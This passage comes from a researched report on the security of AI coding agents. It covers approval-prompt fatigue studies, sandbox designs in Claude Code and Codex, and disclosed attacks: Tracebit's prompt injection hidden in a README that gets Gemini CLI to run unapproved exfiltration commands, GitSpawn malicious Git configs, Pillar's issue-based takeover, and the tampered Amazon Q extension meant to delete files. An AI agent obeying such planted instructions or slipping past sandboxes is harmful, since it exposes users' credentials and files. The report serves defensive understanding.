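The comparison with plans is more informative because it shows that Claude Code's users do push back when they have something to judge. But a plan also differs from a command in that it arrives once, before the work begins, and proposes how to do the job. A user who wants one detail changed chooses to keep planning, which Anthropic presumably counts as a rejection. Much of the 39 percent is therefore probably disagreement about the work rather than suspicion of danger.

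A better test is whether people refuse a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic showed one to 1,053 paid testers among their other prompts, in a test environment rather than their own projects, and only 13.6 percent refused it.

Anthropic published its approval rates while promoting an alternative to permission prompts, so it had an interest in showing that the prompts worked badly. In several studies during 2026, academic researchers asked users about their habits, and the answers broadly support Anthropic's account.

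### Why people stop reading

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who worked with agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approving everything defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

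In the survey, 76.6 percent of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to handle a long series of mostly harmless requests, as long as the dangerous ones look different from the rest.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31 the prompt had included too little information. For example, a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script doesn't show what the script will do to the files.

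The amount of information users get also helps explain why they treat plans and commands so differently. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give users the most information. Most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the least, so users are least informed in the kind of review they do most often.

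Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents, 79 percent of whom used Claude Code. Overall, 64 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Careful code review evidently doesn't carry over to reviewing commands, perhaps because a command's effects may never appear in the finished code.

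Wu and colleagues found that 70 percent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who reported no such knowledge. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many actions they approve. People who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code approved several sensitive kinds of action less casually, but they may simply have been more cautious to begin with.

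All this evidence is self-reported, and the samples were not representative. Users probably described themselves too favorably. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) covers a much smaller group of 16 people, who were questioned before testing a different permission system. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. In Claude Code, a shell command approved out of fatigue can remain in the repository's settings for months.

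An experiment suggests that showing fewer prompts isn't a sufficient remedy. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent doing everyday jobs such as email and purchases. Each person saw the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the original request. One group had to approve actions one at a time. Another first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

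The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked a smaller share of excessive actions than the other group, by about 20 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, and people had approved 133 of them when prompted. Fewer prompts did not make these people more likely to refuse, though the two groups also differed in other ways and none of these people was using a coding agent.

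### The October 2025 sandbox

Anthropic had already begun to rely less on the prompts in October 2025, when it added a sandbox to Claude Code. If users turned the sandbox on, the agent could run shell commands without asking, as long as the commands stayed within limits on files and network addresses.

The file limit lets a command write only inside the working folder. The sandbox sends all network traffic through an outside program that allows connections only to approved sites and prompts the user about new ones. Because the operating system enforces the limits, a hostile setup program in a package the shop's agent installed would face the same restrictions as the agent's own command.

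Anthropic says that either limit would fail without the other. Without a network limit, an agent manipulated by a prompt injection could read private keys and send them to an attacker. Without a file limit, it could change parts of the system outside the sandbox and use them to regain network access.

The network limit is especially important under the default settings. According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, commands can read nearly the whole computer unless the user excludes particular folders. Of Willison's three conditions for data theft, the sandbox therefore leaves access to private data largely in place and mainly restricts sending data out. This lets ordinary tools find the files they need, but a mistake in the list of approved sites can expose much more than the project's files.

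Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. The figure comes from the company's staff, who may know the tool and its settings better than most customers do, and it doesn't measure accidents or thefts. The remaining prompts should be more useful than the ones that disappear, since many concern commands that would go beyond the sandbox's limits.

On the same day, Anthropic introduced a web version of Claude Code that runs on the company's servers. This version keeps the user's Git credentials outside the sandbox. When the agent tries to push code, a separate service checks the request, including whether it targets the permitted branch (line of development), and only then adds the real credential. A hijacked agent can still request a push, but it can't copy the credential because it never receives it.

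Anthropic claimed in its October post that the sandbox "ensures that even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated", but its later documentation says that isolation reduces the impact of a breach without eliminating the risk. An agent that can write to the project folder can still damage the project, and one that can reach any outside site may be able to leak what it has read.

Like the Codex sandbox, the local sandbox does not restrict MCP servers. It also does not restrict Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow the permission rules instead. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. An administrator can change that setting so that the commands fail instead.

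Some people never turn on the sandbox because of the upkeep. In March 2026 Anthropic described sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new ability needs configuring and some programs don't work inside it. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, which brings back the usual permission prompt. A prompt also appears when a program tries to contact a new site. If the user agrees, the program can usually reach that site from then on, so how well the network limit works still depends on how carefully the user reads the prompt.

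## Codex CLI and the restricted workspace

Codex CLI launched with a sandbox, six months before Claude Code got one, although the sandbox at first worked only on Macs. OpenAI released the program on 16 April 2025 under the Apache 2 licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute the code. In *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, Kahn (2025) described it as the company's first significant open-source tool since 2019. In the README, OpenAI warned that the program might contain bugs and invited bug reports and code contributions.

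### Suggest, Auto Edit and Full Auto

At launch, users chose one of three levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent could do without asking | What needed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest (the default) | Read files in the repository | Edits, and any command that did more than read |
| Auto Edit | Read and edit files | All shell commands |
| Full Auto | Read and edit files, and run commands under restrictions | Nothing listed |

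Codex's Suggest mode worked much like Claude Code's permission prompts. If a Claude Code user turned off the prompts, the agent's commands ran with all of the user's rights. Codex's Full Auto mode also skipped prompts, but its commands had no network access and could write only to the current folder and temporary files. Codex warned users who chose Auto Edit or Full Auto in a folder that Git wasn't tracking, because they might have no earlier version to restore.

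The README's first example of Full Auto was a request for a to-do list app, and OpenAI promised that Codex would "install any missing dependencies". This conflicted with the restriction on network access, because a command can't download a dependency without it. OpenAI planned to let users choose specific commands that could use the network, once it was confident in additional safeguards.

The restrictions also depended on the operating system. On a Mac, Codex ran each command through Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, which also restricted any program the command started. On Linux, Codex had no sandbox by default. OpenAI advised Linux users to run Codex in a container, with a firewall that blocked everything except OpenAI's model service. Willison searched the code on launch day and found a sandbox only for macOS, built on a tool that Apple's manual lists as deprecated.

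By November 2025 Codex also had a Linux sandbox, which Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, described as strong. Windows took longer, and OpenAI still had no suitable sandbox for it in September 2025, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*. Its engineers considered Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, but an agent inside it couldn't work directly on the user's existing project. They eventually built their own sandbox.

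### Two separate settings

The original scale set both how much a command could do and how often the agent had to ask. OpenAI later split these into two settings. In OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, the sandbox mode determines what a command can technically reach, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask.

Codex CLI has three sandbox modes. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run commands without approval in the workspace, which consists of the current folder and temporary folders. The third mode, danger-full-access, removes the limits on both files and the network.

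The two main approval policies are "on request", in which the agent asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and "never", in which it never asks. Users can combine either policy with any mode. Read-only with "never", for example, lets the agent study a project and report on it but not change anything, which suits unattended automated checks. OpenAI recommends workspace-write with "on request" for folders that Git tracks, and read-only for other folders. Users can also have an automatic reviewer handle some approval requests.

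Codex's workspace-write mode limits writing much more than reading. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises its file access as "read anywhere", so a command can still open private files outside the project. Within the project, Codex makes Git's records and its own settings folder read-only. Otherwise, a command could change those settings and affect a later session.

### Downloading one package

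The online shop's agent, which has to install a time-zone package to repair the failing discount test, shows how the modes differ in practice.

In read-only mode, the agent can read the test and work out that the package is missing, but it has to ask before it changes any code or runs the package manager.

In workspace-write mode, the agent can edit the two faulty lines and run the test without asking. It can also start the package manager, but OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that package managers and test runners inherit the limits on the agent's commands. The download therefore fails unless the agent asks for network access and the user agrees. Under the "never" policy, the agent can't ask, so it must work without the package or give up.

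With full access and no prompts, the agent downloads and installs the package immediately.

The choice of mode also determines what the package's own setup program can do:

| Setting | What happens to the download | Limits on the package's setup program |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, on request | The agent asks first | None from the sandbox, if the user lets the command run outside it |
| Workspace-write, on request | The agent asks for network access | The same |
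| Workspace-write, never ask | It fails | The program never arrives |
| Workspace-write with the network on | It succeeds without a prompt | It can write only in the workspace, but can read and send out much more |
| Full access, never ask | It succeeds without a prompt | None from the sandbox |

The second row involves more risk than the prompt may suggest. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) explained that developers could approve commands "to run with full access". A developer who approves a download this way also lets the setup program run with the developer's own permissions. Turning on network access within workspace-write keeps the limit on writing but lets every command the agent runs use the network.

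A user can limit this network access to a list of approved sites, such as the one that hosts the package. The list takes effect only if the user also turns on a proxy, a program that checks each connection against it. Without the proxy, commands with network access can contact any address.

### Codex in the cloud

OpenAI released a version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers on 16 May 2025, a month after the command-line program. *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes an agent that works on each task in a separate container, usually for one to 30 minutes. The container holds a copy of the user's repository but none of the other files on their laptop.

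The cloud agent works offline by default, so anything it needs from the internet must be downloaded before it starts. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, a setup script installs the project's packages, using any secrets the user has stored for it, and Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts. When the agent finishes, the user sees its answer and a comparison of the old and new code. If the setup script installed the time-zone package, the shop's agent could fix the test without prompting the user.

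This arrangement protects credentials better than the local sandbox does. A command on the laptop may be able to read a password saved in another folder, but the cloud agent never has the stored secrets in its environment. It also can't damage the user's own disk by mistake. However, the user has to know in advance what the job will need, and in the first version nobody could correct the agent while it was working.

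Users soon ran into these limits. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a programmer reported that stored secrets weren't reaching the setup script, which needed a GitHub token to download packages from private repositories. In another thread, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a programmer's software called other companies' language models, so it needed its keys while the agent ran and tested it. OpenAI offers ordinary environment variables for values that must last through the task, but the agent can read them. If a program needs a real key during testing, hiding the key from the agent also stops the program from working.

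On 3 June 2025 OpenAI began letting users give the cloud agent internet access. They could allow all sites, write their own list or start with a preset list of common package sources, and they could also restrict the types of request the agent made. Willison called this sensible because access stayed off by default and users who turned it on could limit it to a list. But *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, showed that an attacker could use prompt injection to take control of an agent restricted to the preset list. Sites that distribute software to the public accept material from almost anyone, so an approved site can still carry an attacker's content.

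### The cost of working offline

Turning off the network blocks many ordinary programming tasks, such as installing packages, reading current documentation, pushing work to colleagues and testing a program against a database on another server. As a partial substitute for reading the web, Codex by default searches an index of pages that OpenAI maintains, without fetching the live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to pages that an attacker has just altered, though OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

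The workspace restrictions affect scheduled jobs most, because nobody is there to approve an exception. A March 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* warns that background jobs in workspace-write mode fail when they need the network or have to change files outside the workspace. It also warns that full access makes these jobs riskier, and recommends rules that let only selected commands run outside the sandbox.

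The company gave less careful advice to users who wanted commands to use the network without prompts. Its May 2026 security page pointed them to full access, with a warning to be cautious. Full access also removes the file limit. The same page explains how to turn on the network inside workspace-write, which keeps that limit, but this takes more configuration than full access, which takes a single option. Programmers whose downloads keep failing therefore have a reason to choose full access.

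It isn't clear how many people do so. Inventive HQ's *Codex Sandbox Modes*, a guide updated in October 2026, says most people use the workspace-write preset day to day, which is plausible because OpenAI recommends it. Anthropic has published figures on how many sessions begin without prompts, but they cover a different product, whose users had different reasons for turning the prompts off.

In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) reported that its employees can use only the read-only and workspace-write modes, not full access, and can't override this restriction. Commands can reach expected sites, the system blocks some others, and unfamiliar ones need approval. The company also lets some common, harmless commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt. This suggests that programmers can work within the limits if someone maintains the exceptions. OpenAI has a security team to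 do that, unlike a programmer working alone.

### Limits compared with prompts

During the shop's repair, Claude Code would prompt the user at least four times under its original defaults. Codex in workspace-write mode would prompt about twice, once for the download and once for the commit, which needs approval because Git's records are read-only inside the sandbox. OpenAI gives approval fatigue as a reason for this design.

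The sandbox saves time and, more importantly, works when nobody is paying attention. The network limit blocks a theft even if the model has followed a hidden instruction and the user is away. An approval prompt can prevent the same theft only if the user reads it, understands the command and refuses, which few people did in Anthropic's own test.

Prompts have the advantage of covering actions inside the project. An agent in workspace-write mode can delete the programmer's unfinished work without asking, and Git can't restore uncommitted changes. In July 2026, a Codex agent deleted data by mistake. OpenAI recommends committing often and starting each job with no uncommitted changes, which limits the loss if the user remembers to do it.

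The sandbox also restricts the agent's commands but not the later use of files they create or change. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that other tools or users can run an altered script outside the original sandbox. If a prompt injection leads the shop's agent to add harmful lines to the program that starts the website, the sandbox permits the edit because the file is in the workspace. When the programmer later starts the website from an ordinary terminal, those lines run with all of the programmer's rights. An approval prompt before the edit would have shown the change, though a careful reading of the finished code might also catch it.

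A sandbox also leaves the hardest decisions to the user. Most of the remaining prompts are requests to leave the sandbox, and Yan's experiment with standing rules suggests that people who see fewer prompts don't necessarily refuse more of the bad ones. For routine commands, though, the sandbox is the better starting point, because its protection doesn't weaken as users approve more prompts.

### The settings in late 2026

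OpenAI moved further from prompt-by-prompt approval in August 2026. Codex had offered a third approval policy, "untrusted", which asked before running any command outside a small trusted set, even if the sandbox would have allowed it. According to Vaughan, OpenAI removed this policy in version 0.149.0, released on 20 August, and sessions that still request it now stop with an error. Users can write rules to check particular commands, such as pushing code, and those who want to approve every edit can still use read-only mode.

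OpenAI also began removing an old shortcut named after Full Auto. Automated jobs that relied on it have to specify their sandbox mode, and Vaughan advises against choosing full access unless the job needs it.

A third change fixed a weakness in the sandbox. Vaughan reports that on Linux and Windows, Codex had allowed access to some files when it couldn't determine whether its rules covered them. It has blocked such access since version 0.150.0, which OpenAI released on 26 August, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.150.0* (2026). The Mac version already blocked it. If a Mac can't enforce the chosen limits at all, Codex refuses to run the command, whereas Claude Code by default runs it anyway.

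OpenAI is also testing "permission profiles", still in beta in July 2026, as a replacement for the sandbox modes. Each profile combines file and network rules under one name. A user can make selected files unreadable, which the older workspace-write mode didn't offer, and list the sites that commands may contact. The shop's programmer could use a profile to hide the settings file that holds the database password. But the test runs in the same sandbox, so it couldn't read the password either and would fail if it needed the database.

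Like the older modes, profiles don't cover MCP servers. Browser control and commands that the user has allowed to run outside the sandbox also have their own controls. Codex always asks the user before it uses a connected tool labelled as destructive, but this depends on the tool's maker labelling it correctly.

OpenAI is still adjusting network access more than any other part of the restricted workspace. Some programs can't use a proxy, so a list of approved sites was little help to them even when it included the site they needed. In November 2026, OpenAI added an optional way for these programs to reach approved sites from inside the Linux sandbox, according to Navigara's log of changes to the Codex code.

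## Gemini CLI and code from strangers

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025. Two days later, the security company Tracebit told Google that malicious instructions in a project could make the agent run commands its user had never approved, allowing an attacker to steal data.

Google first rated the problem as severity 4. On 23 July it raised the rating to the much more serious severity 1 and escalated the report to the product team. It released a fix in version 0.1.14 on 25 July, four weeks after Tracebit reported the problem. Tracebit published its findings on 28 July, the date the two companies had agreed on.

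The attack began with a common request, asking the agent to explain code that someone else wrote. Tracebit gave the examples of reviewing an open-source library and a job applicant's work. If the online shop were hiring, its programmer might download an applicant's sample project, start Gemini CLI in the folder and ask what the code does.

### Three weaknesses in one attack

Tracebit built a test project from a harmless Python script and a README containing the text of a well-known software licence. Within the licence text it hid a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions to the model. An experienced programmer recognises the licence within a few words and stops reading, but the model processes the whole file.

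Gemini CLI required the user's approval before running a shell command, so the hidden instructions weren't enough on their own. Users could approve a command for the rest of the session to avoid repeated prompts. The instructions therefore had the model start with a simple text search of the README, which looked harmless and which many users would approve for the whole session. The next command resembled the approved search but also contained a harmful command. Gemini CLI checked only the search part against the user's earlier approval, then ran everything without another prompt.

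The third weakness was in the display. Gemini CLI normally showed every command it ran, including those the user had approved in advance, but Tracebit found a way to keep the harmful part off the screen. Seeing it would not have prevented the theft, because the command was already running, but the user could at least have replaced the stolen credentials.

In the demonstration, the command sent the user's environment variables to another computer after only two inputs from the user. On the shop programmer's laptop, those variables might include the database password or a key to the company's cloud account. The same attack could have deleted files or given the attacker continuing access to the machine. The attack met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft because the variables were private, the README came from a stranger and the shell could use the network.

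The attack could fail if the user declined to approve searches for the whole session or the model ignored the instructions. Tracebit described the attack as reliable but gave no success rate. Tracebit also tried it on Codex and Claude Code, which did not appear vulnerable. Both analysed commands more thoroughly before comparing them with the user's approvals, and their models seemed more resistant to the hidden instructions. This comparison covers one kind of attack in the summer of 2025, and researchers later found other ways for a malicious project to run code through both agents.

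### The fix and the search for victims

Since version 0.1.14, Gemini CLI has asked permission for every command in a request, according to SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration*. Tracebit explains that if someone tries the same attack on the fixed version, the malicious command appears on the screen and the user has to approve the additional programs it needs. Google repaired the check and the display, but the model can evidently still follow the hidden instructions, so protection depends on the user reading the prompt and refusing. Few of Anthropic's paid testers later did so.

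In a statement that ITPro's *A flaw in Google's new Gemini CLI tool could've allowed hackers to* also carried, Google said its security model centred on "robust, multi-layered sandboxing". The company said Gemini CLI worked with several sandboxing tools and showed a permanent red warning to anyone who did not use one. But Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default, so new users had only the warning. Even a sandbox would have stopped this theft only if it blocked the network or kept the credentials out of the agent's environment.

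No victims appear in the public reports. Tracebit described a demonstration, and CyberScoop's *Researchers flag flaw in Google's AI coding assistant that allowed for 'silent'* reported that Google had patched the flaw before the disclosure. Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting Affecting @google/gemini-cli package* (2025), an entry in a database of software flaws, lists the attack as a proof of concept, meaning that someone had shown it could work.

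The lack of known victims does not show that nobody was attacked, because Gemini CLI's logs appeared to record what the user typed but not the model's replies or the commands it ran. Tracebit could only suggest that worried users look for hidden instructions in the folders where they had run the agent. Several other people had independently found at least the faulty command check before the fix came out, so an attacker could have found it too.

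In November 2025, *From Prompt to Exploit* (Tokarev, 2025) described two more flaws in Gemini CLI, which the security company Cyera had found with the help of language models. One was a command injection, in which a program runs part of its input as a command, and the other was a prompt injection. Either could let an attacker run any command with Gemini CLI's privileges. Google fixed both.

### Unattended runs and project settings

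The most severely rated flaw in Gemini CLI affected machines with no user present. Many software projects have GitHub start a program automatically when someone files an issue or proposes a change, and that program can be a coding agent that sorts issues or reviews code. The agent runs on a temporary server, often with credentials for the project, and the material it reads may come from anyone with a GitHub account.

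OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reproduces Google's advisory of 24 April 2026. Google explained that Gemini CLI, when run unattended, had automatically trusted the folder it was working in and loaded any settings it found there. When a person started it at a terminal, they had to trust the folder first. If a server used Gemini CLI to review a stranger's proposed change, the folder contained the stranger's files, and the settings among them could make the server run the stranger's commands.

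Novee Security, which found this weakness, said the commands ran on the host system before the agent's sandbox had started, according to The Hacker News (2026). Kovacs reported in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* that the attack involved no prompt injection and no decision by the model. Gemini CLI read a settings file and applied it without checking who had written it. Novee said this gave an outsider access to any credentials and source code that the automated job could reach. An attacker could then have altered software that other people download, which is known as a supply chain attack.

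The advisory rates the problem 10.0 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale of severity. Google gave every factor in the base score its worst value. An attacker could act over a network, with little difficulty, without an account on the target and without any action by a user. The effects on secrecy, accuracy and availability were all high and extended beyond Gemini CLI itself. The score reflects only how bad an attack could be. OffSeq's *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* reported no known attacks outside research.

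Google scored the flaw 10.0 on version 3 of the severity scale, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a June record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it 7.8 on that version and 10.0 on version 4. Scores can differ because assessors have to decide, for instance, whether planting a file in a project counts as an attack over the network.

Google's advisory also covers a second weakness, which, unlike the first, required misleading the model. Gemini CLI has a mode that approves every tool request automatically. A project was supposed to be able to limit this mode to a short list of harmless shell commands, but Gemini CLI ignored the details of the list, so allowing one command allowed every shell command. Google had recommended a strict list for jobs that sort issues from the public, so projects that followed this advice would have had good reason to think they were safe.

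Researchers at Pillar Security found that the second weakness could have let anyone able to file a public issue use hidden instructions to take over Gemini CLI's own repository, from which Google distributes the program (Lisichkin, 2026, *My Agentic Trust Issues*). Pillar reported its findings on 16 and 20 April, and Google had fixed the flaw by 24 April, according to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*. Lisichkin attributes the critical rating to this weakness and press coverage of Novee's work attributes it to the trusted settings, but Google gave both weaknesses a single score.

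Pillar Security went further in an August follow-up, *A WIF Of Fresh Access*. It describes how Pillar's researchers began with hidden instructions in a public issue and combined the ignored list with a leaked credentials file. They gained permission to edit nearly everything in a working Google Cloud project (a collection of servers, data and services under one account).

Version 0.39.1 made Gemini CLI respect the list of commands and stop trusting folders automatically in unattended use. Google warned that existing jobs would not load their project settings until someone marked the folder as trusted, and that some might fail without an error message. It told users to mark the folder as trusted if a job read only colleagues' work, and to follow its security guidance first if the job read strangers' work. Trusting a folder is now a deliberate choice, but a project still has to do it if it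 needs its settings loaded while an agent reviews strangers' code.

### GitSpawn and the opened folder

On 1 September 2026 the security company Manifold Security disclosed a similar problem, which it called GitSpawn, in seven agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws in them. Manifold said it had found the same pattern in other agents that it didn't name.

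Git lets a project keep its own settings in a hidden folder, and some of these settings name a program for Git to run. One such setting helps Git find changed files faster. Many coding agents run Git as soon as they start, to check which version of the project they are in and what has changed. If the settings name an attacker's program, Git runs it with all the permissions of the person who started the agent.

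The harness starts Git without any request from the model, so the usual protections don't apply. OpenAI confirmed in its record of the flaw that in Codex the program ran outside the sandbox and without a prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent it ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder, and in Qwen Code it ran before the user had logged in. According to the advisory for goose, another open-source agent, the command ran before goose had contacted the model.

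The folder has to arrive with Git's hidden settings already inside. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) explains that cloning a project, the usual way to download one from GitHub, does not copy the original's local settings. A zip archive, shared drive or USB stick can preserve them. If the shop's programmer had taken over the website from a previous developer, the whole project might well have arrived this way. Agencies and freelancers are therefore more exposed than people who work only with projects from GitHub.

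Cloning doesn't protect against every flaw of this kind. Digital Matters mentions a separate flaw in Claude Code, which Anthropic fixed in June 2026, that did require the victim to clone a malicious project. The company Mindgard found that Cursor, an AI code editor, looked for a copy of Git in several places, including the project folder, so a project could supply a false one. Mindgard reported this in December 2025 and published the details seven months later. Cursor had still not fixed the flaw by then, according to The Hacker News (2026).

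Vendors handled GitSpawn very differently. The table gives the status of each agent in September 2026:

| Agent | Status | Response to the reports |
|---|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in version 1.44.0 | Acknowledged the flaw and published an advisory |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.131.0 of the command-line program, and in the desktop apps | OpenAI published three records, crediting three separate research groups |
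| Cursor | Fixed | Closed the report as a duplicate |
| Claude Code | Start-up flaw fixed by version 2.1.196; a second flaw, in a code-review command, still open | Anthropic closed both reports as duplicates |
| Qwen Code | Not fixed in version 0.22.3 | Alibaba accepted the report |
| Grok Build | Not fixed in version 1.0.13 | xAI closed it as a duplicate of a report it had labelled "informative" |
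| Hermes Agent | Not fixed in version 0.21.0 | No assessment after six attempts to make contact |

Manifold retested the unfixed agents on 1 September. In an article dated 28 September, Digital Matters still listed the second Claude Code flaw as unresolved. It advised users to run at least version 2.1.265 and to check the Git settings of any project that arrives as a folder before starting an agent there. It also warned that changing Git's settings for the whole computer doesn't solve the problem, because a project's own settings override them.

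In *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, paddo (2026) writes that the vendors closed five of Manifold's reports as duplicates, meaning others had already found the same flaws. This suggests that the flaws were easy to find. The same month, The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* covered another shared flaw, a plugin flaw called Plugin4Shell.

### A problem that VS Code fixed in 2021

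Microsoft had fixed the same weakness in its code editor, VS Code, almost five years earlier. VS Code had also run Git as soon as a user opened a folder, but since version 1.63.1, released in 2021, it has waited until the user trusts the folder. JetBrains fixed a similar problem in its editors. According to paddo, the researcher Justin Steven published a long account in March 2022 of how projects could abuse Git's settings, with a list of affected programs. The makers of coding agents therefore had a public description of both the danger and a remedy before any of their products existed.

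The problem can return after a fix, as it did in Claude Code. In November 2025, with version 2.0.34, Anthropic stopped the agent from running one Git command before the user had trusted the folder. The security company Sonar, which described the flaw publicly in April 2026, said that a related problem remained after that change, and Anthropic fixed it in a later release. Manifold found the original start-up behaviour again in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026.

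paddo argues that Anthropic's more recent fix differs from Microsoft's in an important way. Microsoft delayed all use of Git until the user trusted the folder. Anthropic, on paddo's reading of Manifold's report, removes dangerous settings each time a part of Claude Code runs Git. A programmer who adds a new feature has to remember to do the same there. The code-review command was a later addition to Claude Code, and it failed to remove one of the dangerous settings. OpenAI's three records likewise concern three different Git settings, and Git has others that can name a program.

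Microsoft's approach is easier to apply consistently, but it depends on the user's answer to a question about trust. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, found weak trust dialogs in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. In Claude Code, a cloned project could run code outside the sandbox after a single keypress, or with no keypress on an unattended server. Someone who has just downloaded a project to work on it will probably choose to trust it. Removing the dangerous settings protects even that person, provided the developer removes all of them, so an agent benefits from both measures.

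### A misled model or a trusting program

One way to sort these flaws is to ask whether the attack would have worked against a model that never obeyed a hidden instruction:

| Flaw | Would it still have worked? | What ordinary software did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tracebit's attack on Gemini CLI, 2025 | No | Checked commands badly and hid part of what ran |
| Gemini CLI's trusted settings, 2026 | Yes | Accepted a stranger's settings without asking |
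| Gemini CLI's ignored list, 2026 | No | Allowed commands that the list did not permit |
| GitSpawn, 2026 | Yes | Let a project choose a program for Git to run |

Better model training can reduce the risk from the two flaws that depend on the model's behavior, but not from the other two. As Manifold wrote of GitSpawn, "The vulnerability is not in the model, or in anything new." Similarly, a user who reads every permission prompt carefully has a good chance of stopping an attack like Tracebit's on the fixed version of Gemini CLI, but GitSpawn triggers no prompt.

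The two kinds of failure also need different tests after a repair. A program that trusts the wrong file usually does so every time, so one test can show whether the repair worked. paddo made a harmless project with a suspicious Git setting and ran Claude Code 2.1.259 in it non-interactively. The program named in the setting didn't run, although it did when paddo used Git directly. With prompt injection, a model's behaviour varies between runs, so developers have to repeat the test many times and express the result as a percentage.

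Some attacks need both failures. In February 2026, Cursor disclosed a vulnerability to one such attack, with a severity of 8.1 out of 10, and fixed it in version 2.5. The Hacker News reports that the user only had to clone a malicious project and ask for an explanation of the code. The project's instruction file for agents led Cursor's agent to run a routine Git operation in another folder. Git then worked as designed and ran a program that the attacker had placed there.

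It is unclear whether the model in that case was misled. Programmers write instruction files so that agents will follow them, and the requested operation was a normal part of working with Git. Assaf Levkovich, a researcher at Novee, argued that such an agent "is not doing anything the user didn't implicitly authorize". A model trained to refuse obviously hostile instructions might well follow this one, because the harmful part was in a program that the model had no reason to read.

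## Tampered extensions, packages and plugins

In a software supply-chain attack, an attacker adds harmful material to a product that the user chose to install. The attacker tampers with it somewhere between its maker and its users, often using a stolen publishing credential, and the normal update system delivers the tampered version. The shop's programmer has good reason to be wary of a stranger's project, but much less reason to suspect an update to a tool from Amazon or a package that millions of people use.

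Such attacks are older than coding agents. In 2018 a volunteer handed a popular JavaScript package, event-stream, to a stranger, and a later release contained code for stealing bitcoin. In 2020 up to 18,000 customers of the American company SolarWinds installed a tampered update to its network software. The US government later said the attackers had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The number of people who use a product is therefore a poor guide to how many an attack harmed.

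### A destructive instruction in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from AWS, available as an extension for the VS Code editor and as a command-line agent. In July 2025, someone added code to the extension that was meant to make the command-line agent delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025). AWS shipped the altered extension on 17 July as version 1.84.0.

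The intruder had obtained an access token for the extension's public repository, according to AWS (2025). The intruder used it to commit the code, and AWS's release process automatically included the code in the next version. Nudge Security traces the break-in to a pull request.

According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the added code ran whenever the extension started, but the attack failed because a syntax error kept the code from passing the instruction to the agent.

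AWS's first public account, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), dated 23 July, credited security researchers with reporting an attempted code change and said that the issue had not affected end users. It left out an important fact, acknowledged in the fuller bulletin, that AWS had distributed the malicious code with the extension. Both statements can be true if "affected" means damaged, but someone who read only the first would not have learned that the code might be on their computer.

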